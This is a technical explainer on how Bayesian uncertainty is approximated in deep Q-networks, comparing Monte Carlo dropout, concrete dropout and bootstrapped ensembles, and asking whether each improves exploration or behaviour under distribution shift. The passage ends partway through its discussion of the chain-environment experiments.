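# Bayesian uncertainty in deep Q-networks: how it is approximated and whether it improves behaviour under distribution shift

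## What a deep Q-network learns and what it means to be uncertain about it

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward an agent will go on to collect if it takes each available action. DQNs are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards instead of copying labelled examples. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and tested it on seven Atari 2600 games, using the same network design for each. It beat earlier learning programs on six games and a human expert on three.

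The standard network outputs one number per action, with no indication of how much experience supports it. The number can look equally ordinary whether the agent has seen a screen ten thousand times or never. Bayesian methods replace this number with a probability distribution over the values that are plausible given the agent's experience. The distribution could improve how the agent explores during training, help an engineer spot unfamiliar inputs, or help the agent act better after its inputs change, but success at one of these does not imply success at another.

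### States, actions and the temporal-difference target

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. In a video game the state might be the last few frames of the screen, the action a joystick position and the reward a change in the score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward after taking it and following some policy $\pi$ from then on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

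$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards of the steps that follow.

The network of Mnih and colleagues takes four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels as the state and has one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. One pass through the network therefore gives the Q-values of all valid actions in that state.

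The true Q-values are unknown, so a DQN derives its training labels from the Bellman equation, which the Q-values of the best possible policy satisfy. In this equation, the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The DQN fills in its own estimate of the next state's value to get the temporal-difference (TD) target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, or just $r$ if the game ends at $s'$. For example, if the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the network's estimate for the best next action is 20, the target is 20.8. If its estimate for the current action is 18, the TD error is 2.8, and training pushes that estimate upward.

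Two devices keep this process from running away with itself. A replay buffer stores past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, the most recent million frames in the Atari work, and training draws random batches from it, because consecutive frames are too alike to make good training data in sequence. A target network, which is a frozen copy of the weights, supplies the estimate inside the target. The 2013 version simply held the previous iteration's weights fixed; the usual form now, described by Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, refreshes a separate copy at intervals. With $\theta$ for the weights in training, $\theta^-$ for the frozen copy and $\mathcal{D}$ for the replay buffer, the DQN loss is

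$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Gradient descent changes $\theta$ and treats everything containing $\theta^-$ as a constant. During play, the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The agent has no other exploration strategy, and $\epsilon$ does not depend on how familiar the screen is.

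### Ignorance and chance

Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Lockwood and Si (2022) explain in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that benchmark designers therefore add "sticky actions", a random chance that the game repeats the previous action whatever the agent selects. If a jump from a ledge in such a game succeeds three times in four, an agent that has never tried it has no data on what the jump is worth. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more experience can reduce it. After ten thousand attempts, the agent's estimate of the jump's average value is close to exact, but the next jump still has a one in four chance of failing. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the environment and practice cannot remove it.

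Uncertainty about the mean return can be confused with randomness in the returns because both produce a spread of numbers. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) separates the distribution over the mean return, given the data, from the distribution of individual returns. More data narrows the first but leaves the second as wide as the environment makes it. An agent that explored by seeking out wide distributions of returns would therefore keep choosing the noisiest action forever. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the example of a fair coin. After many flips, beliefs about the probability of heads concentrate near 0.5, while a model of the outcomes puts its mass at 0 and 1. The paper uses this example to criticise "distributional" reinforcement learning, a family of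 methods that learn the spread of returns and whose name can cause this confusion.

The boundary between chance and what is predictable depends on the model's inputs as well as the environment. Lockwood and Si point out that adding an input feature can make seemingly random outcomes predictable. For example, a DQN can infer which way a ball is moving from four frames but not from one.

### A posterior over value functions

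Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ measures how probable the recorded data would be if $\theta$ were right. The posterior gives high probability to weights that fit the data and were plausible before the data were seen. Because each setting of the weights determines a Q-value for every state and action, a posterior over weights is also a posterior over value functions. Sampling one $\theta$ from it therefore gives one complete value function.

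The usual likelihood assumes that TD errors follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right]^2\right)$$

The Gaussian likelihood follows from the DQN's loss, because the negative logarithm of a Gaussian is the squared error, up to a scale factor. Ordinary DQN training therefore searches for the single most likely $\theta$, and a Gaussian prior adds a penalty on large weights. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) calls the Gaussian likelihood a convenient design decision, and its tests reject that assumption in every environment tried.

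A case with one action and stable labels illustrates the formula. If the prior on the action's value has variance 100 and the labels have noise variance 25, the posterior variance after $n$ labels is $1/(n/25 + 1/100)$. Four labels reduce the posterior standard deviation from 10 to about 2.4, and a hundred reduce it to 0.5, while individual labels still vary with a standard deviation of 5. But the designer chooses the noise standard deviation $\sigma$, and if the designer sets it to 2.5 when the true value is 5, the same hundred labels give a posterior standard deviation of 0.25, half what it should be. Van der Vaart and colleagues tune $\sigma$ for performance, as is normal practice, and a value tuned for high scores may not give accurate error bars.

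The integral in Bayes' rule cannot be computed for a real network, so every practical method approximates the posterior. Even an exact posterior would have a second problem. The likelihood has a term for each recorded transition and none for situations the agent never met, so far from the data the posterior depends on the prior and on how the network extrapolates. Distribution shift puts the agent in these situations. Osband and colleagues observe that if an agent has so far received no reward, every member of an ensemble (several estimators trained side by side) may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in unseen states, and their agreement will look like confidence. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a simple curve-fitting task, where the spread of a ten-member ensemble collapsed in the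 gaps between clusters of training points.

### Why this is not ordinary regression

A DQN is trained on labels that include its own estimate of the next state's value, whereas the labels in ordinary regression come from outside the model. If that estimate is uncertain, so is the label. Uncertainty about the value of a state must therefore include uncertainty about the later states it leads to. For example, an agent's estimate of the value of entering an unexplored corridor should be uncertain even if the result of the first step is known exactly.

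Osband and colleagues show how easily this fails, with two states. State 1 leads to state 2 for certain and without reward, so, leaving discounting aside, their values are equal. Say the agent's belief about state 2 is a distribution $Y$ with variance $\sigma_Y^2$, and it must learn a distribution $X$ for state 1 by minimising the expected squared gap between them. If the method treats $X$ and $Y$ as independent, that gap is

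$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

Nothing done at state 1 can change $\sigma_Y^2$. The minimum therefore has $\mu_X = \mu_Y$ and $\sigma_X = 0$, which makes the agent completely certain about state 1 even though it is unsure about the state one step away. More data or a more flexible network will not help, because the error comes from assuming that the two values are independent when they are the same quantity. One remedy is to train each sampled value function on targets produced by that same function.

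Another is to carry the variance back explicitly. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, prove that a recursion shaped like the Bellman equation gives an upper bound on the posterior variance of Q-values under a fixed policy:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \mathbb{E}[P(s' \mid s,a)]\, u(s',a')$$

Here $\nu$ is the local uncertainty about the reward and next state at a single step, and $u$ is $\nu$ plus the average uncertainty of whatever follows. The proof covers undiscounted games of fixed length with bounded rewards, in which no state recurs within an episode.

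The recursion must add variances rather than standard deviations. In one example, one action gives a single noisy reward and ends the game, while another starts a chain of $H$ steps whose small independent rewards have the same total variance, $\sigma^2$. After $n$ tries of each, the two actions are equally uncertain, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A method that sums standard deviations along the chain gets $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$ instead, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. When the chain had ten steps and the short action was better, an agent that summed standard deviations took far longer to discover this than one that used the recursion.

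The posterior in a Bayesian DQN may not describe uncertainty about the true Q-values. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, object that the likelihood changes whenever the target weights do, so the meaning of the posterior shifts during training. They also object that the usual construction ignores uncertainty in the target weights themselves. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, argue that when the target network is fixed, the posterior describes uncertainty about the output of the Bellman operator, which maps a value function to its one-step update, reward plus discounted next value. As data accumulate, this posterior can narrow to a single point, which will be wrong if the frozen estimate of the next state's value is wrong. They instead make the target's dependence on the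 value function explicit and learn a value function consistent with its own update. The DQN variants in common use do not do this, so their error bars are best read as a measure of agreement with the current targets unless an experiment shows that they measure more.

### From a posterior to an action

Two agents with the same posterior can behave in opposite ways, because they may use different decision rules to turn it into a choice of action. Suppose five value functions drawn from a posterior rate two actions as follows.

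| Action | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus one | Mean minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Right | 18 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 7.2 | 18.2 | 3.8 |

An agent that maximises the mean goes right, 11 against 10, and the spread has no influence on it at all.

Thompson sampling draws one value function and takes the action with the highest value under it. Right has the higher value in draws 1, 3 and 5, and left has the higher value in draws 2 and 4, so the agent goes right three times in five, in proportion to the probability that right is the better action. In a game with many steps, the agent needs to keep the same draw for a while, or it will set off towards a distant goal and turn back. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes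 an ensemble agent that picks one member at random and follows it for a fixed number of steps before picking again.

An upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of one, right scores higher, 18.2 to 10.6, and the agent goes right every time until experience reduces the standard deviation. Van der Vaart and colleagues note that bounds that are too narrow do more harm than bounds that are too wide, because they can keep the agent from ever trying the best action, while wide bounds waste trials on poor ones.

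A lower confidence bound subtracts the same amount, which gives left a score of 9.4 and right a score of 3.8. The agent therefore chooses left, giving up one point of expected reward to avoid an action that might be worth only 2. Even slight caution is enough to change the choice, since any multiple above about 0.15 favours left. The same ten numbers can thus support exploration in training and caution in use, so a result obtained with one rule is little evidence about the other.

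### What can shift, and what uncertainty might do about it

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) state is one unlike those seen in training. Experiments on DQNs commonly involve four kinds of shift, which test uncertainty in different ways.

With noisy observations, the game is unchanged but the network receives a corrupted view of it, as it would from a failing camera. Charpentier and colleagues add noise of increasing strength, and at the extreme replace the state with random values unrelated to the task. An uncertainty estimate has its best chance of detecting this kind of shift because the input itself looks unusual.

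Changed dynamics are harder to notice. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines such a change as a switch, at some episode, from one set of transition probabilities to another. For example, the floor might become slippery. A DQN's uncertainty depends only on the state and action, so in states the agent visited often in training, the network still returns the same values, which are now wrong, with the same narrow spread. The uncertainty can rise only once slipping takes the agent to unfamiliar states.

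New levels keep a game's rules and general look but change the layout. High uncertainty is not always appropriate here, since a well-trained agent may play well on a level it has never seen.

Finally, an action can be unfamiliar. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play and cannot try actions itself. The states may all be familiar while some actions never occur in the record. The TD target takes a maximum over all actions, recorded or not, and a maximum over noisy estimates tends to be too high. In the table above, the larger of the two values in each draw averages 14, though neither action has a mean above 11. An online agent would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent cannot, so the error remains and training passes it back to earlier states. To address this, *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*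 (2026) samples many Q-values for each state and uses them to build a set of values the agent should guard against.

Charpentier and colleagues want a dependable agent to do three things, each tested by a different experiment. It should learn faster through better exploration, which is measured by reward during training. It should detect unfamiliar states, which is measured by whether its uncertainty is higher on them, regardless of what it then does. It should also behave better under shift, which is measured by higher reward or fewer accidents in the altered environment. Detection and good behaviour can diverge. Since no agent can do well everywhere, Charpentier and colleagues want uncertainty to be high where the agent fails to generalise, so high uncertainty on a level it would have handled counts against the agent.

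Researchers mostly score detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD state receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. Suppose three familiar states score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD states score 3 and 5. The OOD state scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the OOD states tended to receive lower scores than the familiar ones, so relying on the score is worse than guessing.

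AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not establish that the error bars are the right size or show where an engineer should set the threshold for handing control to a person. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, Diaz-Bone and colleagues labelled states as familiar or OOD by how often the policy visited them, then computed both the AUROC and the correlation between the uncertainty and the actual error in the estimated values. The correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together, but it is also unaffected by such scaling, so it does not check the size of the error bars either. The choice of OOD states matters as much as the method under test. Screens of pure static are easy to distinguish from a game, so a high AUROC on them is weak evidence that the method would detect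 a slippery floor.

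## Dropout as an approximate posterior

Dropout can produce many slightly different value functions from one trained network. It was originally designed to prevent overfitting. Each training pass switches off a random selection of units by setting their outputs to zero, which stops the units from depending too heavily on one another. After training, standard practice leaves every unit on and scales the weights down to compensate. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which also switches units off at decision time and uses the variation between passes as a measure of uncertainty.

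### From random masks to a standard deviation

Let $k$ be the probability that a unit stays on, so that a dropout rate of 0.1 means $k = 0.9$. A mask $\omega$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each unit, and each entry is a one with probability $k$. In training, every transition gets a fresh mask, and gradient descent reduces the squared TD error of the thinned network plus a penalty on large weights:

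$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - Q(s,a;\theta,\omega)\right)^2\right] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $y$ is the TD target and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight-decay penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (Cini, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020) uses a loss of this form for a DQN and points out that the Bayesian interpretation requires the penalty.

At decision time, the network evaluates the same state $T$ times with $T$ fresh masks. Each pass counts as one draw from the approximate posterior over value functions. The mean over the passes is the value estimate, and their variance is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

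$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q(s,a;\theta,\omega_t), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q(s,a;\theta,\omega_t)^2 - \hat{Q}(s,a)^2$$

If four passes give an action the values 9, 11, 10 and 14, the estimate is 11, the variance is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.9.

Gal and Ghahramani add a constant $1/\tau$ to this variance when they predict a label instead of a mean, to account for noise in the labels. They set $\tau = k\ell^2/(2N\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of data points and $\ell$ is a length-scale that the designer chooses for the prior. Because $1/\tau$ is the same for every state, it doesn't help distinguish familiar states from new ones.

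Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel. Thompson sampling needs only one pass per decision, since the agent draws one dropout mask and takes the action with the highest Q-value under that mask.

### What the variational argument establishes

The case for calling these passes posterior samples rests on variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. With $W$ for the network's random weights and $q(W)$ for a member of the family, the method minimises

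$$-\int q(W)\,\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)\,dW + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(W)\,\Vert\,p(W)\right)$$

The first term is small when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior. For dropout, a draw from $q$ is the trained weight matrix with randomly chosen columns set to zero.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) derive the link in a separate appendix. They start from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A covariance function sets how closely the values at two inputs vary together. They choose one that averages over infinitely many random hidden units, then replace that average with a finite sample of units, which gives an ordinary network with one hidden layer. They approximate the posterior over each group of weights with a mixture of two narrow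 Gaussians, one centred on the trained values and one on zero. They then estimate the first term of the objective with a single random mask per data point and approximate the second by a penalty on squared weights. The result is squared error plus weight decay, the loss that dropout training already minimises. An engineer can therefore apply the method to an existing dropout network without retraining it.

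The derivation shows that dropout training searches for the best $q$ in a particular family, but not that the best $q$ is close to the posterior. When the dropout rate is fixed in advance, training can adjust only the weights, and each sampled weight is either its trained value or zero.

The derivation also has a gap. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) show that the KL divergence is undefined for this family, because dropout's distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of points, and a Gaussian prior gives any such set probability zero. To avoid this, earlier work had proposed adding a little noise to the points or restricting the prior to a grid. Hron and colleagues prove that, after subtracting a constant that grows without limit, both methods lead to the same well-defined objective, whose gradients match those of the original. Dropout training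 therefore has a rigorous objective, but they leave open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation of the posterior.

The derivation also does not correct the error that makes a DQN certain about a state one step away from an unknown one. Osband and colleagues list dropout among the methods that have this error, and even a perfect approximation of the regression posterior would not correct it.

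Most of the original evidence for the method came from regression. On ten standard datasets, Gal and Ghahramani found that dropout gave a higher predictive log-likelihood than two competing approximations. This score is higher when predictions are accurate and their error bars are a suitable size. The test points came from random splits of the same data, so these results concern inputs similar to the training data.

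They also used networks to extrapolate a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, with about 200 data points. The spread of predictions grew with distance from the data in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. It stayed bounded in networks of tanh units, whose output levels off. The network's uncertainty far from its data therefore depended on the designer's choice of unit.

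### The Q-network experiment

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method in a simulated two-dimensional world. The agent has nine "eyes" that point ahead at different angles, and each detects the colour of whatever is in front of it. The agent chooses among five actions, which control two motors at its base. It gets a reward for reaching a red circle, a penalty for reaching a green one, and smaller rewards for walking straight and for not facing walls.

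"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) compares two Q-networks of the same structure. One used $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, the standard rule for DQN. The other applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 before every weight layer and used Thompson sampling, drawing a new random dropout mask each time it chose an action. After an initial 25 batches of random moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 more batches, while the $\epsilon$-greedy agent took 175 batches to reach the same reward.

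After about 1,000 batches, however, the dropout agent stopped improving. Gal and Ghahramani explain that it was still sampling random moves, whereas by then the $\epsilon$-greedy agent only exploited what it had learned.

The early lead is evidence that dropout can speed up learning on this task. The two agents differed in both training and exploration, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of Thompson sampling from dropout's effect on overfitting. The environment also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment provides no evidence about behaviour under distribution shift.

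### Why more data need not narrow the spread

One would expect the plateau if the spread between masks does not shrink with experience. Osband and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the masks and the dataset. Repeating every observation a thousand times does not change that average, so an agent that relies on dropout would have the same best weights and the same spread of predictions as if it had seen the data once.

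The proof holds the weight decay fixed, while Gal and Ghahramani's formula for $\tau$ implies that $\lambda$ should fall as data accumulate. That adjustment does not solve the problem, as a network with a single weight shows. Its prediction is $\theta$ when the weight is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the keep probability is 0.9, the labels average 10 and weight decay is negligible. Apart from terms that do not depend on $\theta$, the expected squared error is

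$$0.9\,(\theta - 10)^2$$

so training sets $\theta = 10$. Nine passes in ten then return 10 and the tenth returns 0. The mean prediction is 9, the variance is $10^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 9$ and the standard deviation is 3.

This calculation does not depend on the number of labels, so the standard deviation is 3 whether there are ten labels or ten million. In the earlier one-action example, with a noise variance of 25, the standard deviation of the exact posterior falls from about 1.6 after ten labels to about 0.0016 after ten million.

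In this example the spread depends on the size of the value. Labels that average 100 would give a standard deviation of 30, and labels that average 0 would give a standard deviation of 0, even after a single observation. A lower confidence bound would therefore penalise high-value actions, however familiar they were. The spread also depends on the network's width. If 100 units share the prediction, Osband and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.33, but this reduction comes from the size of the network, not from the data.

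A choice between two slot machines, one of which pays slightly better, shows how this affects exploration. Suppose one such weight estimates each machine's payout, and the agent has already learned both payouts correctly. With probability 0.09 the mask switches off only the better machine's weight, and with probability 0.01 it switches off both and the agent must guess. The agent therefore picks the worse machine 9.5% of the time, however long it plays. Osband and colleagues prove that for any fixed dropout rate, network width and weight decay, the expected loss from wrong choices in this problem grows in proportion to the number of plays. With a more reasonable posterior approximation, Thompson sampling's loss grows only about as fast as the logarithm of that number.

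These proofs use very simple models, but Osband and colleagues found that the spread also failed to converge as they added data when they used a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. They also tried dropout on a grid task whose reward requires a long, exact sequence of moves. Even after they tuned the dropout rate and how often the agent drew a new mask, the agent could not solve large versions of the task.

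An earlier experiment had the opposite problem. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) fitted a dropout network to twenty noisy points with a gap between them. The uncertainty fell almost to zero wherever there were data, despite the noise. They attribute this to the ability of a large network, trained for long enough, to fit every data point under every mask, including the outliers. Dropout's spread can therefore narrow, even with only twenty points, but the cause may be the network's size and the length of training.

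### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept much of this objection. They note that at a fixed dropout rate a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and that removing it entirely would require weights of zero, which could not fit the data. In supervised learning, an engineer can try several rates and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but in reinforcement learning the data keep growing, so the agent would have to start again with a new rate after each episode. Cini and colleagues add that the distribution of the data also changes as the policy improves.

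Concrete dropout instead learns each layer's rate by gradient descent, along with the weights. It minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, W) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\left(\frac{\ell^2 k_l}{2}\lVert M_l\rVert^2 - K_l\,\mathcal{H}(k_l)\right)$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are an input and its label, $M_l$ is the trained weight matrix of layer $l$, $K_l$ is the number of units feeding it and $k_l$ is their keep probability. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(k) = -k\log k - (1-k)\log(1-k)$ is greatest at 0.5, so the last term pushes the dropout rate up towards one half, and more strongly in wide layers. Its weight falls as $1/N$. With enough data the first term dominates and pushes the rate towards zero.

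Gradient descent cannot adjust the rate through masks that jump between 0 and 1. Gal and colleagues therefore replace each mask entry with a smooth substitute,

$$\tilde{z} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log k - \log(1-k) + \log u - \log(1-u)\right]\right)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $t$ is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. Most values of $\tilde{z}$ lie very close to 0 or 1, but a small change in $k$ now produces a small change in $\tilde{z}$.

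Learning the dropout rate in principle fixes the failure to concentrate, since the spread can now vanish as data accumulate, but the spread may not shrink at the right speed. In the one-weight example, with a noise variance of 25 and negligible weight decay, the objective after $N$ labels is lowest at a dropout rate of $1/(1+e^{2N})$. After ten labels the standard deviation is below 0.001, whereas the exact posterior's is 1.6. It is this small because the network can represent uncertainty only by mixing 10 with 0, and ten labels make 0 very implausible. Osband and colleagues note that, in general, learning the rate gives no guarantee about the speed of convergence or the error relative to exact inference.

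The effect is less drastic in wide networks. Gal and colleagues fitted a noisy straight line using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic standard deviation fell too. They measured this deviation on test inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so the result shows that uncertainty falls with more data but provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

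They also applied the method to an agent balancing a pendulum on a cart. The uncertainty fell as the agent gained experience, and its total reward matched that of an agent with a fixed dropout rate of 0.1. The dropout was in a model that predicted the cart's motion, so the experiment did not test uncertainty in Q-values.

Cini and colleagues do use concrete dropout in a DQN, to correct the TD target's tendency to be too high. They count how often each action has the highest value across the passes, then average the actions' mean values, weighted by those frequencies. For the five draws tabulated earlier, the weights are 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, which gives 10.6 instead of the inflated 14. Here the uncertainty improves the training target and need not affect exploration.

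Dropout did less well in a dialogue system. Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, trained DQNs to help a simulated user find a restaurant in Cambridge, choosing among 14 system actions, and averaged the results over three runs. Exploring with ordinary or concrete dropout did not make the agents learn faster than $\epsilon$-greedy did. They also tested the agents under distribution shift, training them with errors in 15% of the user's input and testing them with errors in 45%. Both dropout agents finished well behind an agent with a Gaussian distribution over each weight, while a plain DQN nearly matched that agent by the end of training. The trained system always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so this second test measures the robustness of the learned policy and does not show whether a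 more cautious decision rule would have helped.

### Uncertainty away from the data

The spread of dropout's predictions must widen where data are absent as well as narrow where they are plentiful. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) compared how dropout's spread widens with that of Gaussian processes and of Bayesian neural networks whose weights were sampled from the posterior by a Monte Carlo method. They fitted the models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy one-dimensional curve, leaving a gap in the middle, and also tested them outside the range of the training data. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

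The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both became more uncertain in the gap in the data and beyond its edges. Dropout's uncertainty stayed roughly constant across the range and was sometimes lower away from the data than near it. A two-dimensional version, which compared dropout only with a Gaussian process, gave the same result. The dropout network's errors were large in the region without data, but its variance was no higher there, and a variance like this cannot be used to detect unfamiliar states.

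This result seems to conflict with the carbon dioxide experiment, in which the spread of a ReLU network's outputs did grow. Those networks were much larger, with four or five layers of 1,024 units, and the test inputs lay beyond the end of the record. A ReLU network's output can keep growing as the input moves away from the data, and the spread between masks may grow with it, as in the one-weight example. The output does not keep growing this way in a gap between data points. If this explanation is right, dropout would detect extreme inputs more easily than unfamiliar combinations of ordinary ones.

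The 2025 comparison covers small regression problems with fixed labels, not Q-values, and mostly uses a single dropout rate. Its Bayesian network used tanh units and its dropout network used ReLU, so the two differed in activation function as well as inference method. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are necessary before rejecting the dropout method outright.

They also trained the dropout network from several random starting points. Each network had the same flat uncertainty, but the networks disagreed most where data were scarce. Pooling their predictions therefore made the uncertainty rise there, and the pooled uncertainty matched the Bayesian methods even more closely when they trained the networks without dropout.

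## Bootstrapped ensembles and random prior functions

Networks trained from different random starting points disagree most where data are scarce, and a Q-learning agent can use that disagreement to decide what to try. Osband and colleagues built Bootstrapped DQN on this idea in 2016. It estimates the uncertainty of value functions with the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new datasets of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate on each. The spread of the results measures how much the estimate depends on the sample.

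### Several heads on one network

In a Bootstrapped DQN, shared layers process the state, and $K$ heads each output their own Q-value for every action. In the Atari version, ten heads share the convolutional layers, which extract visual features from the screen. Each head has its own 512-unit layer and output layer.

At the start of an episode the agent picks one head at random, and it takes that head's highest-valued action until the episode ends. It stores every transition in the replay buffer together with a mask $m_1,\dots,m_K$, which records which heads may learn from it. The training loss for one transition is

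$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\left(r+\gamma\, Q_k(s',a_k^*;\theta^-) - Q_k(s,a;\theta)\right)^2, \qquad a_k^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a';\theta)$$

In Double DQN, the TD target uses the current weights to select the next action and the frozen copy to estimate that action's value. This reduces the overestimation caused by taking the maximum.

If each mask entry is a coin flip, every head learns from a random half of the data. Drawing the entries from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 comes closest to resampling with replacement, because the number of times an item appears in a large resample approximately follows that distribution. Setting every entry to one gives every head all the data, so the heads can differ only through their random initial weights and their targets.

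Each head's target uses only that head's own estimate of the next state's value. In the earlier two-state example, the agent became certain about state 1 because it treated the two values as independent. With separate heads, if head 3 gives state 2 a high value, training raises head 3's value for state 1, while head 7 can keep both values low, so the heads' disagreement about state 2 carries back to state 1. Osband and colleagues point out that dropout lacks this property because each random mask trains against a target computed with a different random mask.

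### Why the agent keeps one head for an episode

Suppose the only reward lies twenty steps to the right, an episode lasts twenty steps, and five of the ten heads rate "right" above "left" in every state. An agent that draws one head per episode and follows it throughout reaches the reward in half its episodes. An agent with the same posterior that draws a new head at every step goes right with probability one half each time, so it reaches the reward about once in a million episodes. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for exploration that keeps its direction over many steps.

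No head needs to start with the right plan. Suppose the agent has reached the twelfth state but has never gone right from there. If one head overestimates the value of that untried action, its targets carry the high value back to the eleventh state, then the tenth, and eventually to the start. The next time the agent draws that head, it goes straight to the twelfth state and tries the action. If the action earns no reward, the head's estimate falls.

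### Chains and Atari games

The 2016 experiments include a chain of $N$ states. The agent starts near the left end, where it can easily find a modest reward, but it can earn much more by walking to the far right. Each episode lasts $N+9$ steps, and the highest possible total reward is 10. A chain counts as solved once the algorithm has completed 100 episodes with that total. Without deep exploration, the expected number of episodes needed to solve the chain is at least $99+2^{N-11}$, which is 611 for 20 states and 524,387 for 30.

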